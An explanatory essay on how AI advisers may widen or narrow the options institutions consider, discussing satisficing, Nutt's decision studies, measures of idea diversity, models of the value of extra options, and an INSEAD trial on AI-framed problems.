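# How AI advisers change the range of options institutions consider before deciding

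## How institutions come to consider few options

A hospital, a ministry or a company chooses among options that somebody has already proposed. Decision analysis, the discipline that studies how to choose well, has mostly taken those options as given. Tsoukiàs, who works in the discipline, finds this strange, because the best of a set of bad options is still bad.

Institutions can now use artificial intelligence in the part of the process that decision analysts skipped. An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult before a decision but that does not make the decision itself. Today it is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. A committee can ask an AI adviser to state its problem, suggest options, rank them or summarise a debate. Any of these uses could lead the committee to compare more options than it otherwise would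 have, fewer options, or the same number but more alike. To tell which, we need to know how institutions behaved without such advisers and, judging by the evidence, they seldom compared many options.

### One decision in five steps

A hospital replacing an old, slow electronic records system would go through five steps: framing the problem, listing options, shortening the list, discussing what remains, and choosing.

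The chief executive begins with a memo asking the IT department to find a replacement for the records system. This is a problem framing, a statement of what is wrong or wanted, and it determines what kinds of options count as answers, in this case products that vendors sell. If the chief executive had written instead that doctors spend too much of the day typing, then hiring clerks, scrapping half the compulsory forms or repairing the old software would have counted too. Under the first framing, these options never come up. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, writing about business strategy, hold that the formulation of a problem determines which problem people solve and ultimately how good their solution is. Even at this stage, the chief executive may ask an AI adviser to polish the memo, which leaves the framing as it was, or to suggest other ways to state the problem.

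The IT department then draws up a list. Listed options are all the alternatives that anyone has put forward for a decision, however briefly. Some come from search, as when staff remember a system from a previous job, telephone a neighbouring hospital or send vendors a request for proposals. Somebody has to invent others, such as sharing one system with two nearby clinics. Alexander argued in *The Design of Alternatives in Organizational Contexts* (1979) that creating options usually combines finding and inventing. The list will omit any option that nobody on the team knows of or thinks of. Asking an AI adviser for more options takes minutes.

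Twelve candidates are too many to examine closely, so somebody shortens the list. The considered options are those that the deciders then compare seriously before choosing. Alexander reconstructed some well-documented cases and found that the cut can be severe. The Roskill Commission, a British inquiry that began work in 1968 on where to put a third London airport, started with 78 sites. Its staff reduced these to 29, mainly on surface access, defence and noise, which were important and easy to quantify. The commission knew that other planning considerations mattered too, but the staff had little information on them and applied them by judgement. More detailed cost studies reduced the list to 15, and the commissioners kept five.

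In 1975, a University of Wisconsin committee looking for ways to cope with falling enrolment came up with 39 ideas in a two-day brainstorm. By the end of the meeting it had cut the list to 20, largely because members, with the chairman's tacit support, thought most of the proposals for new investment were impractical. It dropped others when it found that it could not collect the data within three months, or when members heard that the governor's office was only interested in saving money. The university implemented one of the 39. The committee did much of this cutting before anyone had analysed the ideas in detail. Staff can now hand this work to an AI adviser by asking it to score proposals and suggest a shortlist.

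Three records systems reach the hospital's board. Discussion can eliminate an option that looked strong on paper, or keep a weak one under consideration. Foulness, a coastal site, reached the airport commission's final five because one commissioner pressed for it and could mobilise public opinion behind him. A group can also overlook the best option because each member holds only some of the facts in its favour, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Board members may have an AI adviser summarise the papers beforehand or answer questions during the meeting.

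The set of options can change even at the last step, when the institution chooses. The hospital board may send all three systems back, combine parts of two bids, or keep the old software after all. The airport commission recommended Cublington, an inland site, but the government overruled the commission, and the project eventually lapsed. On the evening before the hospital board's vote, a member might ask an AI adviser which system to support.

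The range of options an institution considers depends on how many distinct options there are and how far they differ in kind. Alexander's account of American policy in Vietnam shows why the raw count misleads. In November 1961 the Pentagon set out four courses: an airlift with more advisers; 8,000 to 10,000 troops; 25,000 to 40,000 troops; or a threat to bomb the North, combined with one of the other three. Alexander reads all four as slightly different versions of a single strategy, escalation. In April 1967 the list did include a proposal to disengage, which remained when officials narrowed four options to three, but they never evaluated it seriously.

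Real decisions are messier than the hospital's. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) criticised research on organisations for continuing to assume that a decision is the identifiable outcome of an impersonal process that can be isolated from everything else. People list options while still arguing over the problem, and they judge options while listing them. The five steps are best treated as places to look for a missing option, whatever order the institution takes them in.

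### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decisions in organisations, gave the best-known account of why lists of options stay short. People have to search for options, which takes time and money. So they set a minimum standard, or aspiration level, and stop searching when they find an option that meets it. Simon called this satisficing.

Suppose the hospital wants a system that costs less than $20 million, exchanges data with the laboratory's computers and can be running within two years. It looks at vendors one at a time and signs with the first that meets all three requirements. If each vendor has an even chance of meeting them, the hospital will look at two on average, and half the time it will look at only one. If each has a one-in-ten chance, the average rises to ten. The length of the search depends on how demanding the requirements are. Which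 system the hospital buys also depends on the order in which it looks at vendors, since the next one might have offered a far better system.

Keeney (2021), a decision analyst, describes the same habit in business and calls it alternative-focused decision-making. People usually take the first alternative if it will solve the problem, and think further only if it will not. He recommends that they settle their objectives first. Satisficing can still be sensible when the options are similar and searching is expensive, because a decent system found months earlier may well be better than the best one found later.

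Alexander collects several reasons from the literature on organisations, besides the effort of searching, why searches stay short. People look close to what they already do, and specialists look within their own speciality. Those with power can keep an option off the agenda, or sustain a consensus that makes it unthinkable, which is roughly what happened to withdrawal from Vietnam. An AI adviser makes the next option easier to find, so it weakens the reason Simon gave for stopping, and it might help with the specialists' blind spots. It does little to stop those with power from excluding options, and a manager can settle for its first answer as easily as for a vendor's.

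### Nutt's 356 decisions

Paul Nutt, a management professor at Ohio State University, spent some twenty years collecting decisions from organisations and recording what became of them. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, reported on 356 of these, from medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada. They included mergers and new products, but also pricing, staffing and the purchase of equipment. (Nutt's text puts private firms at about half of the sample, his table at 35 percent.)

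Nutt gathered the cases by interview. For each case, a top executive suggested a current decision and provided documents about it. Nutt then asked the person responsible and one other informant, independently, to describe the steps they had taken. He wrote a summary, and the informants corrected it until it matched what they remembered. He dropped any case in which the accounts still disagreed or lacked detail. He then sorted the cases by the tactics managers had used, and a colleague repeated the sorting with 90 percent reliability.

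Nutt counted a decision as successful if the organisation put it to use. Two informants other than the decision maker reported whether it had, and did so again two years after the first implementation. A merger therefore succeeded if the firms completed it, and a new information system failed if the organisation kept using the old one. This measure is concrete and hard to fudge, but it does not show whether the organisation chose well. A hospital's decision to install a poor records system would count as a success if the hospital put up with the system for two years. Nutt partly answers this objection by reporting that use rose with his informants' ratings of a decision's value, but the same informants reported both.

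About half of the decisions failed. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20 percent of the 356 decisions, or at most 71. The success rate was 70 percent when they did and 56 percent when they did not. Even in a random sample, which this was not, the 14-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points with groups of that size, so the real gap could be anything from 2 to 26 points.

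Nutt traces much of the shortage of options to how managers set a direction at the start, as the hospital's chief executive did with the memo. He found that managers use four tactics to do this.

| Tactic | What the manager starts from | Share of decisions | Still in use after two years | Still in full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A ready-made solution | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| Problem solving | A diagnosis of what is wrong | 26% | 55% | 44% |
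| Objective | A result to reach, with the means left open | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Intervention | A demonstration that performance falls short of a norm, with some possible remedies | 7% | 96% | 92% |

One of his cases shows how adopting one idea can keep an institution from considering others. An air-conditioning manufacturer accepted another company's plan for a solar heat pump and spent eight years trying to develop one component of it. The chief executive never moved on to a different design, and nobody asked what other products might suit the firm. A diagnosis can narrow the search just as much. When a backlog of benefit appeals grew in Ohio, officials assumed slow handling was the cause, so they began to process similar claims in batches. The backlog was growing because a loophole in the law had loosened the eligibility rules. The director discovered the loophole by chance, only after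 the backlog had reached a year. By contrast, a hospital executive set a target for cost reductions and left the department heads free to find the cuts, which they did.

The row for intervention calls for caution because it rests on 26 cases and because managers who used this tactic did more than leave options open. They also spent considerable time explaining to key people why change was needed. That persuasion may explain more of the 96 percent success rate than a wider range of options does, since a decision counted as a success if it was put to use.

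Managers who had set an objective or intervened still had to find options, and Nutt's figures on how they did so bear more directly on the value of comparing several. In 25 cases the managers copied the practice of a single admired organisation, and 59 percent of those decisions were still in use after two years. In 21 cases they combined the best features of several organisations' practices, and 71 percent were still in use. When managers searched once among vendors or consultants, as they did in 34 cases, the rate was 63 percent. When they searched repeatedly, using each round to inform the next, all nine decisions were still in use.

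These are all correlations, because Nutt recorded what managers did rather than assigning them methods. A manager with time, money and willing staff can more easily develop three options, and is also more likely to get any decision adopted. Nutt reports that managers take short cuts when they feel time pressure, so pressure could both reduce the number of options and make the decision fail, even if having few options doesn't cause failure. Nutt's earlier *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (1993), a study of 168 decisions, gives some reason to take this seriously. It found that repeated search did well when the decision was neither important nor urgent and staff support was good. The bias could also run the other way, if managers develop alternatives mainly when a decision is contested and likely to fail. A second option probably does some good, but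 this evidence doesn't show how much of the 14 points it explains.

Popular accounts have been less careful. In *Making great decisions* (Heath and Sibony, 2013), which discussed Nutt's work for executives, the Stanford professor Chip Heath said that leadership teams consider exactly one alternative in 70 percent of all important strategic decisions. The figure appears to come from the 168 decisions of 1993, and it is lower than the share the 1999 article implies. But "important strategic decisions" overstates what Nutt studied. He described his 356 cases as decisions that managers face day to day, and a third of the participants were middle managers. *Smarter executive decision making is within reach*, a strategy+business interview with Heath's brother and co-author Dan, says that 29 percent of organisations consider more than one alternative. This turns a share of decisions into a share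 of organisations, although an organisation may compare three options in one decision and none in the next. McKinsey (2022) repeated the 70 percent figure nine years later, together with Chip Heath's remark that a second alternative improves decisions "dramatically". In Nutt's 1999 data, success was a quarter higher when managers considered several options.

### Studies inside firms

Heath told Sibony about a medium-sized technology firm whose leaders looked back on decisions from ten years earlier and judged which had turned out really well. The share that had was six times higher when the team had considered two alternatives than when it had considered one. The study is Gemunden and Hauschildt (1985), *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions*.

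The sixfold ratio comes from one company. A single firm's leadership makes only so many major decisions, so the groups being compared are small and the ratio between them is unstable. Suppose that 2 of 30 single-option decisions turned out very well, compared with 20 of 50 two-option decisions. The rates are 7 and 40 percent, a ratio of six, but two more lucky outcomes in the first group would cut the ratio to three. The ratings may also be biased, because leaders rating their own past decisions know how things turned out and may remember a decision that went well as one they had weighed properly. A correlation in one firm cannot support the causal claim, made in the sidebar to the conversation, that adding just one alternative makes very good decisions six times more likely.

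Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, asked how some management teams decide faster than others. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of the top team at eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985 and reconstructed ten recent or ongoing decisions, such as whether to form an alliance or launch a new product. Four firms typically took four months or less, while the other four averaged 14 months. Eisenhardt found that the fast teams had considered more options than the slow ones, contrary to what researchers at the time mostly expected. The fast teams considered several options at once, while the slow teams tended to take up a new option only after the previous one had fallen through.

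One fast firm, which Eisenhardt calls Zap, needed cash. It negotiated with several possible partners while also exploring bank loans, venture capital and a public offering. When its preferred partner walked away, the president quickly closed a deal with the second choice. The whole decision took three months. A slow firm, Presidential, explored a single product option for nine months. When that fell through, it had no alternative ready and spent another five months looking for one. Eisenhardt suggests that, besides providing a fallback, having several options lets people compare them, which makes each easier to judge and gives people the confidence to commit. Managers with several options also have less pride invested in any one of them, so they drop a bad one sooner.

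The reasoning is persuasive, but it rests on small counts. Teams at the fast firms had between two and four options per decision, and teams at the slow firms had two each time. For two of the fast firms, the count includes the option of changing nothing. One slow firm, Omicron, compared its options simultaneously and still took a year over one decision and six months over the next. Eisenhardt also acknowledges that she drew her propositions from the same eight firms she uses to illustrate them. The cases therefore suggest a mechanism without testing it, and able executives may simply be both quick and good at handling several options.

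### The case against longer lists

Each option takes time and money to consider. The hospital has to arrange demonstrations, visits to other sites and a proper costing, which take doctors and technicians away from other work. The London airport inquiry analysed sites from June 1968 to December 1970, and the government then rejected the result. Alexander accepts that some limits are indispensable, since no institution can develop every option. But he also reports that some planning specialists thought the inquiry had failed because it narrowed its search too early to one band of sites to the north, even though it had started with 78 options.

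An AI adviser would speed up some of this work more than the rest. It can expand a list of three records systems to thirty within a minute, but visiting a hospital that runs one of them takes as long as before. Options take less effort to add when they come from work already under way. Sibony describes asking everyone who recommends an investment to present their second-best choice too. The second choice rarely beats the same unit's first, but it may beat another unit's, and the people proposing it have usually looked at it already.

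The usual objection to considering more options is that it causes delay. Eisenhardt answers that critics confuse the number of options with the depth of analysis. Her slow teams took a long time, often analyzing only one alternative, while her fast teams analyzed several quickly. Her answer is fair for lists of up to four options, the longest in her data, but her evidence doesn't cover lists of thirty.

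Psychologists also worry about choice overload, in which people with too many options may put off choosing or be less happy with what they choose. In the experiment that made the idea famous, published by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in 2000, supermarket shoppers came across a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. About 30 percent of those who stopped at the table with 6 jams bought a jar, compared with about 3 percent of those who stopped at the table with 24. Other researchers often failed to find the effect. When Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis, the average effect was close to zero, though results varied widely between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman explained part of this variation in a 2015 meta-analysis. Overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, or people do not know what they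 want.

A board choosing a records system could easily meet all of those conditions, so the near-zero average gives it little reassurance. But the experiments mostly involve individuals choosing for themselves, and they compare large sets of options with moderate ones. Even the small jam table held six options, whereas most of Nutt's managers had developed one.

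## Measuring the range of options and what extra options are worth

Alexander could tell from reading the Pentagon's four courses for Vietnam that they amounted to a single strategy. Researchers who compare thousands of lists of options need a numerical measure of range instead. Several exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same list.

### Measuring a six-option list

Suppose the hospital's staff first list three options: buy a records system from vendor A, hire clerks to do the typing, or scrap half the compulsory forms. Someone asks for a longer list, so the staff add vendor B's system, vendor C's system and a lease on vendor A's. The raw count has doubled, but the list still has three kinds of option, because every addition is another way to get a records system from a vendor.

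To count kinds, researchers sort options into groups, or clusters. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) did this for fitness products in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They gave each idea one category for its area of fitness, one for the psychological need it served and one for the form of the product. For example, a portable dumbbell set for holidays came under strength, convenience and traditional equipment. Their scheme has 28 categories, which allow 810 combinations, and a list has a wide range if it covers many of them. The result depends on how researchers define the groups. If they treated leasing as a different kind of option from buying, the hospital would have four kinds.

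Other measures use text embeddings instead of categories. A computer model turns each description into a long string of numbers, which defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual measure of a list is its mean pairwise cosine similarity, which is the average over all pairs of descriptions. A low average indicates a diverse list.

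*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure alongside two others. One compares each idea with the centroid, or average position, of the remaining ideas. The other uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the ideas. The less alike two ideas are, the longer the link between them, so a long average link indicates a diverse list.

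The table applies these measures to the hospital's lists and two others, using invented similarities. In the first three rows, the similarity is 0.9 between options of the same kind and 0.2 between options of different kinds. In the last row, every pair has a similarity of 0.48, chosen to match the average of the other six-option lists. The length of a link is 1 minus the similarity.

| List | Options | Kinds | Mean pairwise similarity | Mean similarity to centroid | Mean link in tree | Total length of tree |
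|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A, clerks, fewer forms | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus three more vendor deals | 6 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Three vendor deals, three ways to hire clerks | 6 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Six kinds of option, every pair equally alike | 6 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 2.6 |

The hospital kept all its original options when it lengthened its list, but the mean similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.48, which wrongly suggests that the range shrank. Any average over a list will mislead in this way when someone adds near-copies. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing lists of equal length or by using the total length of the tree, which rose slightly for the hospital.

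The three longer lists also have the same mean pairwise similarity, although they hold three, two and six kinds of option. *Directed Diversity* (2021), a paper on brainstorming by crowds, warns that this measure is insensitive to tight clusters. The spanning tree, which ecologists already used, distinguishes the three lists because two tight clusters need only one long link to join them, while six scattered options need long links throughout.

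### Wording and meaning

Embedding similarity also depends on how an idea is worded. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people suggested, in different words, eating plenty of fruit every day, and their suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both from a language model, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Language models write more uniformly than people do, so embeddings can make the models' ideas look more alike than they are.

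It is unclear how much this matters. Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase all 400 of their ideas, half from people and half from AI, and 80 to 90 percent of the difference in diversity remained. But Deng and colleagues found that the standardised difference between people and AI was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured with their categories. The categories also have a weakness, because a language model assigned them, although a second model ranked the conditions in the same order. Both teams found AI ideas less diverse under ordinary prompting, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

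### Estimating the pool from repeats

Repeats are a clue to how many distinct ideas a source could produce if people kept asking. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, took the method from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by releasing what they catch and noting how often the same fish turns up again. Suppose a source has T distinct ideas, all equally likely to come up. After N draws, the expected number of distinct ideas is about

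u = T(1 − e^(−N/T)).

The total number of ideas proposed (N) and the number of distinct ideas among them (u) are enough to estimate the size of the pool they came from (T). In one data set, 58 students proposed 290 products for college students, priced under $50. Of these, 271 were distinct, so the estimated pool is about 2,100 ideas, with a 95 percent interval from 1,333 to 3,333.

The estimated size of the pool depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. Kornish and Ulrich asked people to group the ideas, and treated two as identical if at least 70 percent of the raters who saw both said they were. When they lowered the threshold to 50 percent, only 252 ideas were distinct, and the formula gives a pool of about 1,000, less than half the estimate at 70 percent.

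Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, gave nearly the same brief to GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, and estimated a pool of about 3,700 ideas for a plain prompt. They counted two ideas as identical only when their cosine similarity was above 0.8, so a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion, which scored 0.74, counted as two ideas. They also found GPT-4's ideas less diverse, by mean pairwise similarity, than those of a group of students. The estimate therefore does not show that GPT-4 had more ideas to offer than the students.

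Duplicates also show when generating more options has stopped widening the range. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) applied the 0.8 cut-off to research proposals from a language model and reports that generating more of them mostly produced duplicates.

### One list and many lists

Within-list diversity is how much the options on one person's or institution's list differ from each other. Diversity across users is how much the options of separate people or institutions differ. An AI adviser can make the options on each list more varied while making different users' options more alike.

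Imagine three hospitals with the same problem. The first considers buying a new system or repairing the old one. The second considers hiring clerks or using fewer forms, and the third considers sharing a system with nearby clinics or installing dictation software. Each has two kinds of option, and together they have six. Then all three consult the same AI adviser, which gives each the same four: buying, repairing, hiring clerks and installing dictation software. Each hospital now has twice as many kinds of option, but the total across all three has fallen from six to four. This fall in diversity across users who draw on similar AI systems is called homogenisation.

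Deng and colleagues measured the two levels separately. They compared the first idea from each person or AI session, which no earlier idea could have influenced, and then tracked how quickly each list of ten reached new categories. The pattern was much the same as in the hospitals. When prompted to draft short titles and revise them, the model produced lists that ranged more widely than a person's, but the first ideas from separate sessions were still more alike than those from separate people.

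People repeat one another too, so a measure of homogenisation needs a human baseline. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) calculate the average similarity between pairs of AI answers and between pairs of unaided human answers, subtract each from 1, and divide the first result by the second. If the similarities are 0.44 and 0.30, the ratio is 0.56/0.70, or 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that the AI's answers are more similar to one another than people's are. The method is inexpensive because it doesn't require an experiment in which people use the AI, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how far people edit or reject the AI's suggestions.

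A hospital that only wants the best records system for itself can mostly ignore diversity across users. A health ministry has more reason to care, since hospitals that try different systems can learn from each other. Diversity across users also matters within a single committee. If five members each consult the same AI adviser before a meeting, their lists of options may add little to one another.

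### The value of the best option

A wider range of options is worth having if it leads to a better choice, and a simple model gives the expected improvement. The hospital does not know what each option is worth before it investigates. Suppose the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation s. The values of any two options have correlation r, which measures how closely they rise and fall together. Three cloud-based systems would have a high r because they all depend on the hospital's unreliable network.

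The value of option i is then

μ + s√r·C + s√(1 − r)·Zᵢ,

where C is a piece of luck that all the options share and Zᵢ is luck peculiar to option i. All of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two parts have variances rs² and (1 − r)s², which add up to s² as they should, and two options have only the shared part in common, so their correlation is r. The shared luck moves every option by the same amount and averages zero, so it has no effect on which option is best. The best option is the one with the highest Zᵢ. On average it exceeds the mean by

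s√(1 − r)·m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, proved a more general version of this result, which also covers negative correlations.

m(n) is 0 for one option, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The second option adds 0.56, while the tenth adds only 0.05. Biney, DesArmier and colleagues, in *How Often Do Companies Make Right Decisions*, use similar reasoning to explain why Nutt's managers succeeded more often when they had several options. Against a rival with one option, a firm has a one-half chance of having the best option if it has one itself, and a two-thirds chance if it has two. But Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation used it, whether or not it beat a rival. The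 two-thirds figure also assumes that the second option is a real alternative, and the chance falls towards one half if it is nearly a copy of the first.

With s = 1, the best of ten options with a correlation of 0.6 has an expected value of √0.4 × 1.54, or about 0.97, above the mean. For the best of four independent options, the figure is about 1.03. To match that, the hospital would need twelve options at a correlation of 0.6, or more than a thousand at a correlation of 0.9.

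But the four options win by less than 0.06 of a standard deviation, so the ranking would reverse if the ten similar options were better on average by just that much. This could easily happen, because people can make a list more diverse by adding bad options, such as Meincke and colleagues' example of a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart. Kornish and Ulrich found that the ideas least like the others were not generally the most valuable, and that ideas in larger clusters tended to get higher ratings. In the comparison by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's product ideas were more alike than the students' but better on average. A fall in diversity therefore doesn't by itself show that an institution's best option will be worse.

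Extra options can also do harm when examining them uses up resources. Lu, Chen and Chang (2005), in *Are More Alternatives Better for Decision-Makers?*, modelled a person who picks options blindly from a list and loses 5 points for each one examined. With twenty options worth between 600 and 999, the person does best to examine five or six and can expect 956.5 points after these deductions. Adding ten options, all worse than the first twenty, reduces this to 941.4. Adding a single option worth 1,002 instead raises it to 961.4. In this model, adding poor options hurts people who cannot recognise them as poor before examining them.

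### Choosing from uncertain estimates

We have assumed so far that the hospital can see which option is best, but in practice it has only estimates of each option's value. Suppose each estimate is the true value plus an independent error with variance t², and the hospital picks the option with the highest estimate.

The luck that all options share still makes no difference. The remaining differences in true value have variance (1 − r)s², and the errors add t², so the highest estimate is on average m(n)√((1 − r)s² + t²) above the mean. Part of this lead is just error. The real part is the true differences' share of the total variance, (1 − r)s² divided by (1 − r)s² + t². Multiplying the lead by this share gives the expected true value of the chosen option, measured from the mean:

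m(n)(1 − r)s² / √((1 − r)s² + t²).

With s = 1 and t = 1, the ten similar options yield about 0.52 and the four independent ones about 0.73. Errors of judgement reduce the value of the ten by nearly half and that of the four by less than a third. Similar options are harder to tell apart because the true differences between them are small while the errors are just as large. A hospital comparing ten nearly identical systems may choose whichever one had the slickest vendor demonstration. To match the four, the ten would now have to be better on average by 0.21, almost four times as much as before.

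The hospital would probably not notice that the longer list leads to a worse choice, because that list looks better on paper. In this example, the highest estimate among the ten similar options is on average 1.82 above the mean, compared with 1.46 among the four independent ones. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if their estimates are unbiased.

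The size of this effect depends on the errors being independent. A doctor who overrates one cloud system may overrate all of them, and an error that is the same for every option doesn't change their ranking. If the errors among the ten similar options also have a correlation of 0.6, the expected value for those options rises from 0.52 to 0.69, close to the 0.73 for the four. Similar options can also be easier to compare, which would make the errors smaller.

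### Limits of the model

None of the diversity measures estimates r, the correlation between the values of different options. Two records systems with almost identical brochures may differ greatly in value if one of them crashes every week. Dictation software and a cloud records system sound quite different, yet both may fail if the network is unreliable. So a study that finds AI-generated options closer together in an embedding has not shown that their values are more correlated.

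Options also differ in how uncertain they are. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* derives an exact result for three independent normal options with different means and variances, but for longer lists analysts generally have to estimate the value by simulation. If two independent normal options have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3, the better one exceeds the mean by 1.26 on average, about as much as the best of six options with a standard deviation of 1. One highly uncertain option can therefore be worth several safer ones, provided the institution can find out whether it works before committing to it.

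The normal distribution also makes extremely good options rare. If a few options are far better than the rest, the number of options matters more. An exponential distribution with the same standard deviation of 1 has a longer upper tail, and the best of ten independent options drawn from it exceeds the mean by 1.93 instead of 1.54. With four options, the difference is much smaller, at 1.08 instead of 1.03.

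The model also assumes that the hospital will choose only one option. This is reasonable for records systems, since a hospital has no use for two, but it can hire clerks and also scrap half the forms, and benefit from both. Where different kinds of option can be combined like this, the formulas understate what a wide range is worth.

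## Asking AI to frame the problem

A company that makes petrol lawnmowers earns less on each one than it used to. One executive writes a memo blaming high costs, and another writes one blaming a dated product. Managers asked for options will produce quite different lists depending on which memo they read.

| "Profits are falling because costs are high" | "Profits are falling because the product is dated" |
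|---|---|
| Renegotiate with the steel supplier | Develop a battery mower |
| Move assembly to a cheaper plant | License another company's battery system |
| Make five models instead of twelve | Buy a firm that makes robot mowers |
| Close a warehouse | Leave the mower business |

The two lists share no options. The operational options on the left change how the company runs its existing business, while the strategic options on the right change what it sells or which markets it competes in. A manager who had read only the first memo could list twenty options without mentioning batteries.

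This year's accounts do not show which memo is right. Suppose a mower sells for $300 and costs $270 to make, so the company earns $30 on it, down from $60 a few years ago. The cost may have risen from $240. Or it may have been $270 all along, and the company had to cut the price from $330 because customers began to prefer battery mowers. In that case cheaper steel would help for a while, but the price would probably keep falling.

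An analogy can also frame a problem, because it highlights some features of a situation and suppresses others (*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, 2025).

Many of the managers Nutt studied narrowed their search by starting from a diagnosis. Managers can now get a diagnosis from an AI adviser in seconds, before they have thought about the problem themselves.

### The INSEAD trial

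*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students. The trial tested what happens when people ask AI to frame a problem. Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) had registered the design and planned measurements in advance in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*.

Students read a short case about a firm whose profitability was declining. They had to identify the causes, list all the strategic options they could think of and mark the best one. The researchers assigned students at random to three groups, balanced for gender and for experience in consulting:

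- The unaided group did everything without AI.
- The options-only group identified the causes alone, then used a large language model to develop options.
- The full-help group used the model for both the causes and the options.

AI help increased the number of options. "Strategic focus" fell in the full-help group but not in the options-only group. The published abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

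The registration doesn't use the term "strategic focus". Its closest measure is the number and share of options that are strategic rather than operational, so the term probably refers to that share or something close to it. Two coders were to classify the options independently, using a rubric and without knowing which group a student was in. They were also to record whether the options were mutually exclusive and whether each would have the firm continue its current strategy, expand or exit.

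If strategic focus is measured as the share of options that are strategic, it can fall without anyone dropping a strategic option. Suppose a student working alone lists two strategic options, a battery mower and a robot-mower acquisition, and one operational option, a new steel contract. With AI help, the student lists the same three and adds four ways to cut costs. The strategic share drops from 67 to 29 percent, although the list covers more ground. It would be much worse if the AI's diagnosis had led the student to list seven ways to cut costs and nothing else. The options-only group also wrote longer lists without losing focus, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. But the full-help group may still have added operational options without dropping strategic ones.

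In their registration, Kim and colleagues planned for 336 students, 112 per group. The final sample was 9 percent smaller. They also listed about fifteen primary measures, including the length and breadth of the problem statement and the time students took, and made no prediction about strategic focus. If AI had no effect, fifteen independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result 54 percent of the time. These measures overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but one significant result among them is still weaker evidence than if it were the only measure tested.

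Reassuringly, the researchers did not invent the coding scheme to suit the AI result. In *Frameworks and strategic decision-making*, Kim and Wu (2024) list the same measures of options for a trial without AI, which they describe as a repeat of an experiment they first registered in 2022.

### Does the AI's diagnosis act as an anchor?

The INSEAD researchers suggest that AI help with the problem creates "cognitive anchors that bind subsequent search". Anchoring is the influence of an early number or idea on later judgements. A student who reads that the firm's costs are too high would look for options that address that diagnosis, even when the case offers other leads.

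They arrived at this explanation by looking for the one that best fit results they already had. The design supports part of it, because the full-help and options-only groups differed only in whether students used AI to identify the causes. If the fall in strategic focus was not due to chance, that use of AI produced it, but the design cannot show how.

Anchoring predicts a fall in strategic focus only if the AI's diagnoses leaned towards operational causes. If the AI had diagnosed a dated product, anchoring should have produced more strategic options. The planned score for the breadth of each problem statement could show whether students with AI help started from a narrower diagnosis, but the abstract gives no result for it.

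The anchoring might also occur in the model, because a language model's answer depends on the earlier text of the conversation. If students asked for causes and then for options in the same chat, the model would have generated options to fit its own diagnosis, and students could have copied those options without being anchored themselves. Having students ask for options in a new chat would separate the two explanations.

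Alternatively, students who were given a diagnosis may have thought less about the case. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of programming tasks, people spent more time generating ideas when they worked without a language model, and said they engaged more deeply with the problem. If thinking less is the cause, a consultant's diagnosis would do as much harm as an AI adviser's. The INSEAD trial also had no group that used AI to diagnose the causes and then listed options without it, which would have shown whether the AI's diagnosis narrowed people's own ideas.

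Other studies do suggest that people tend to stay with what an AI system first gives them. Designers interviewed for *NexusAI* (2026) settled too early on a model's initial outputs, but only a handful were interviewed. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes stronger evidence from a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned AI agents preferences about how to do an analysis, including which outcome to measure and which population to study, both of which help to frame a problem. Expert analysts who worked with the agents followed these preferences in 86 percent of choices.

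The agents' preferences were random, so the analysts cannot have followed them simply because the agents had better information. But an analyst who ignored the agent would still match it half the time by chance when two choices were equally attractive. Analysts may also have gone along with an acceptable choice to save effort, which is closer to satisficing than to anchoring. Experiments on whether people or AI should go first test a remedy that could help with either.

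### Training people to ask why

If people list a narrow range of options because they accept the first diagnosis of a problem, training them to examine causes might help. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) tested such training with and without AI. Several of the team worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

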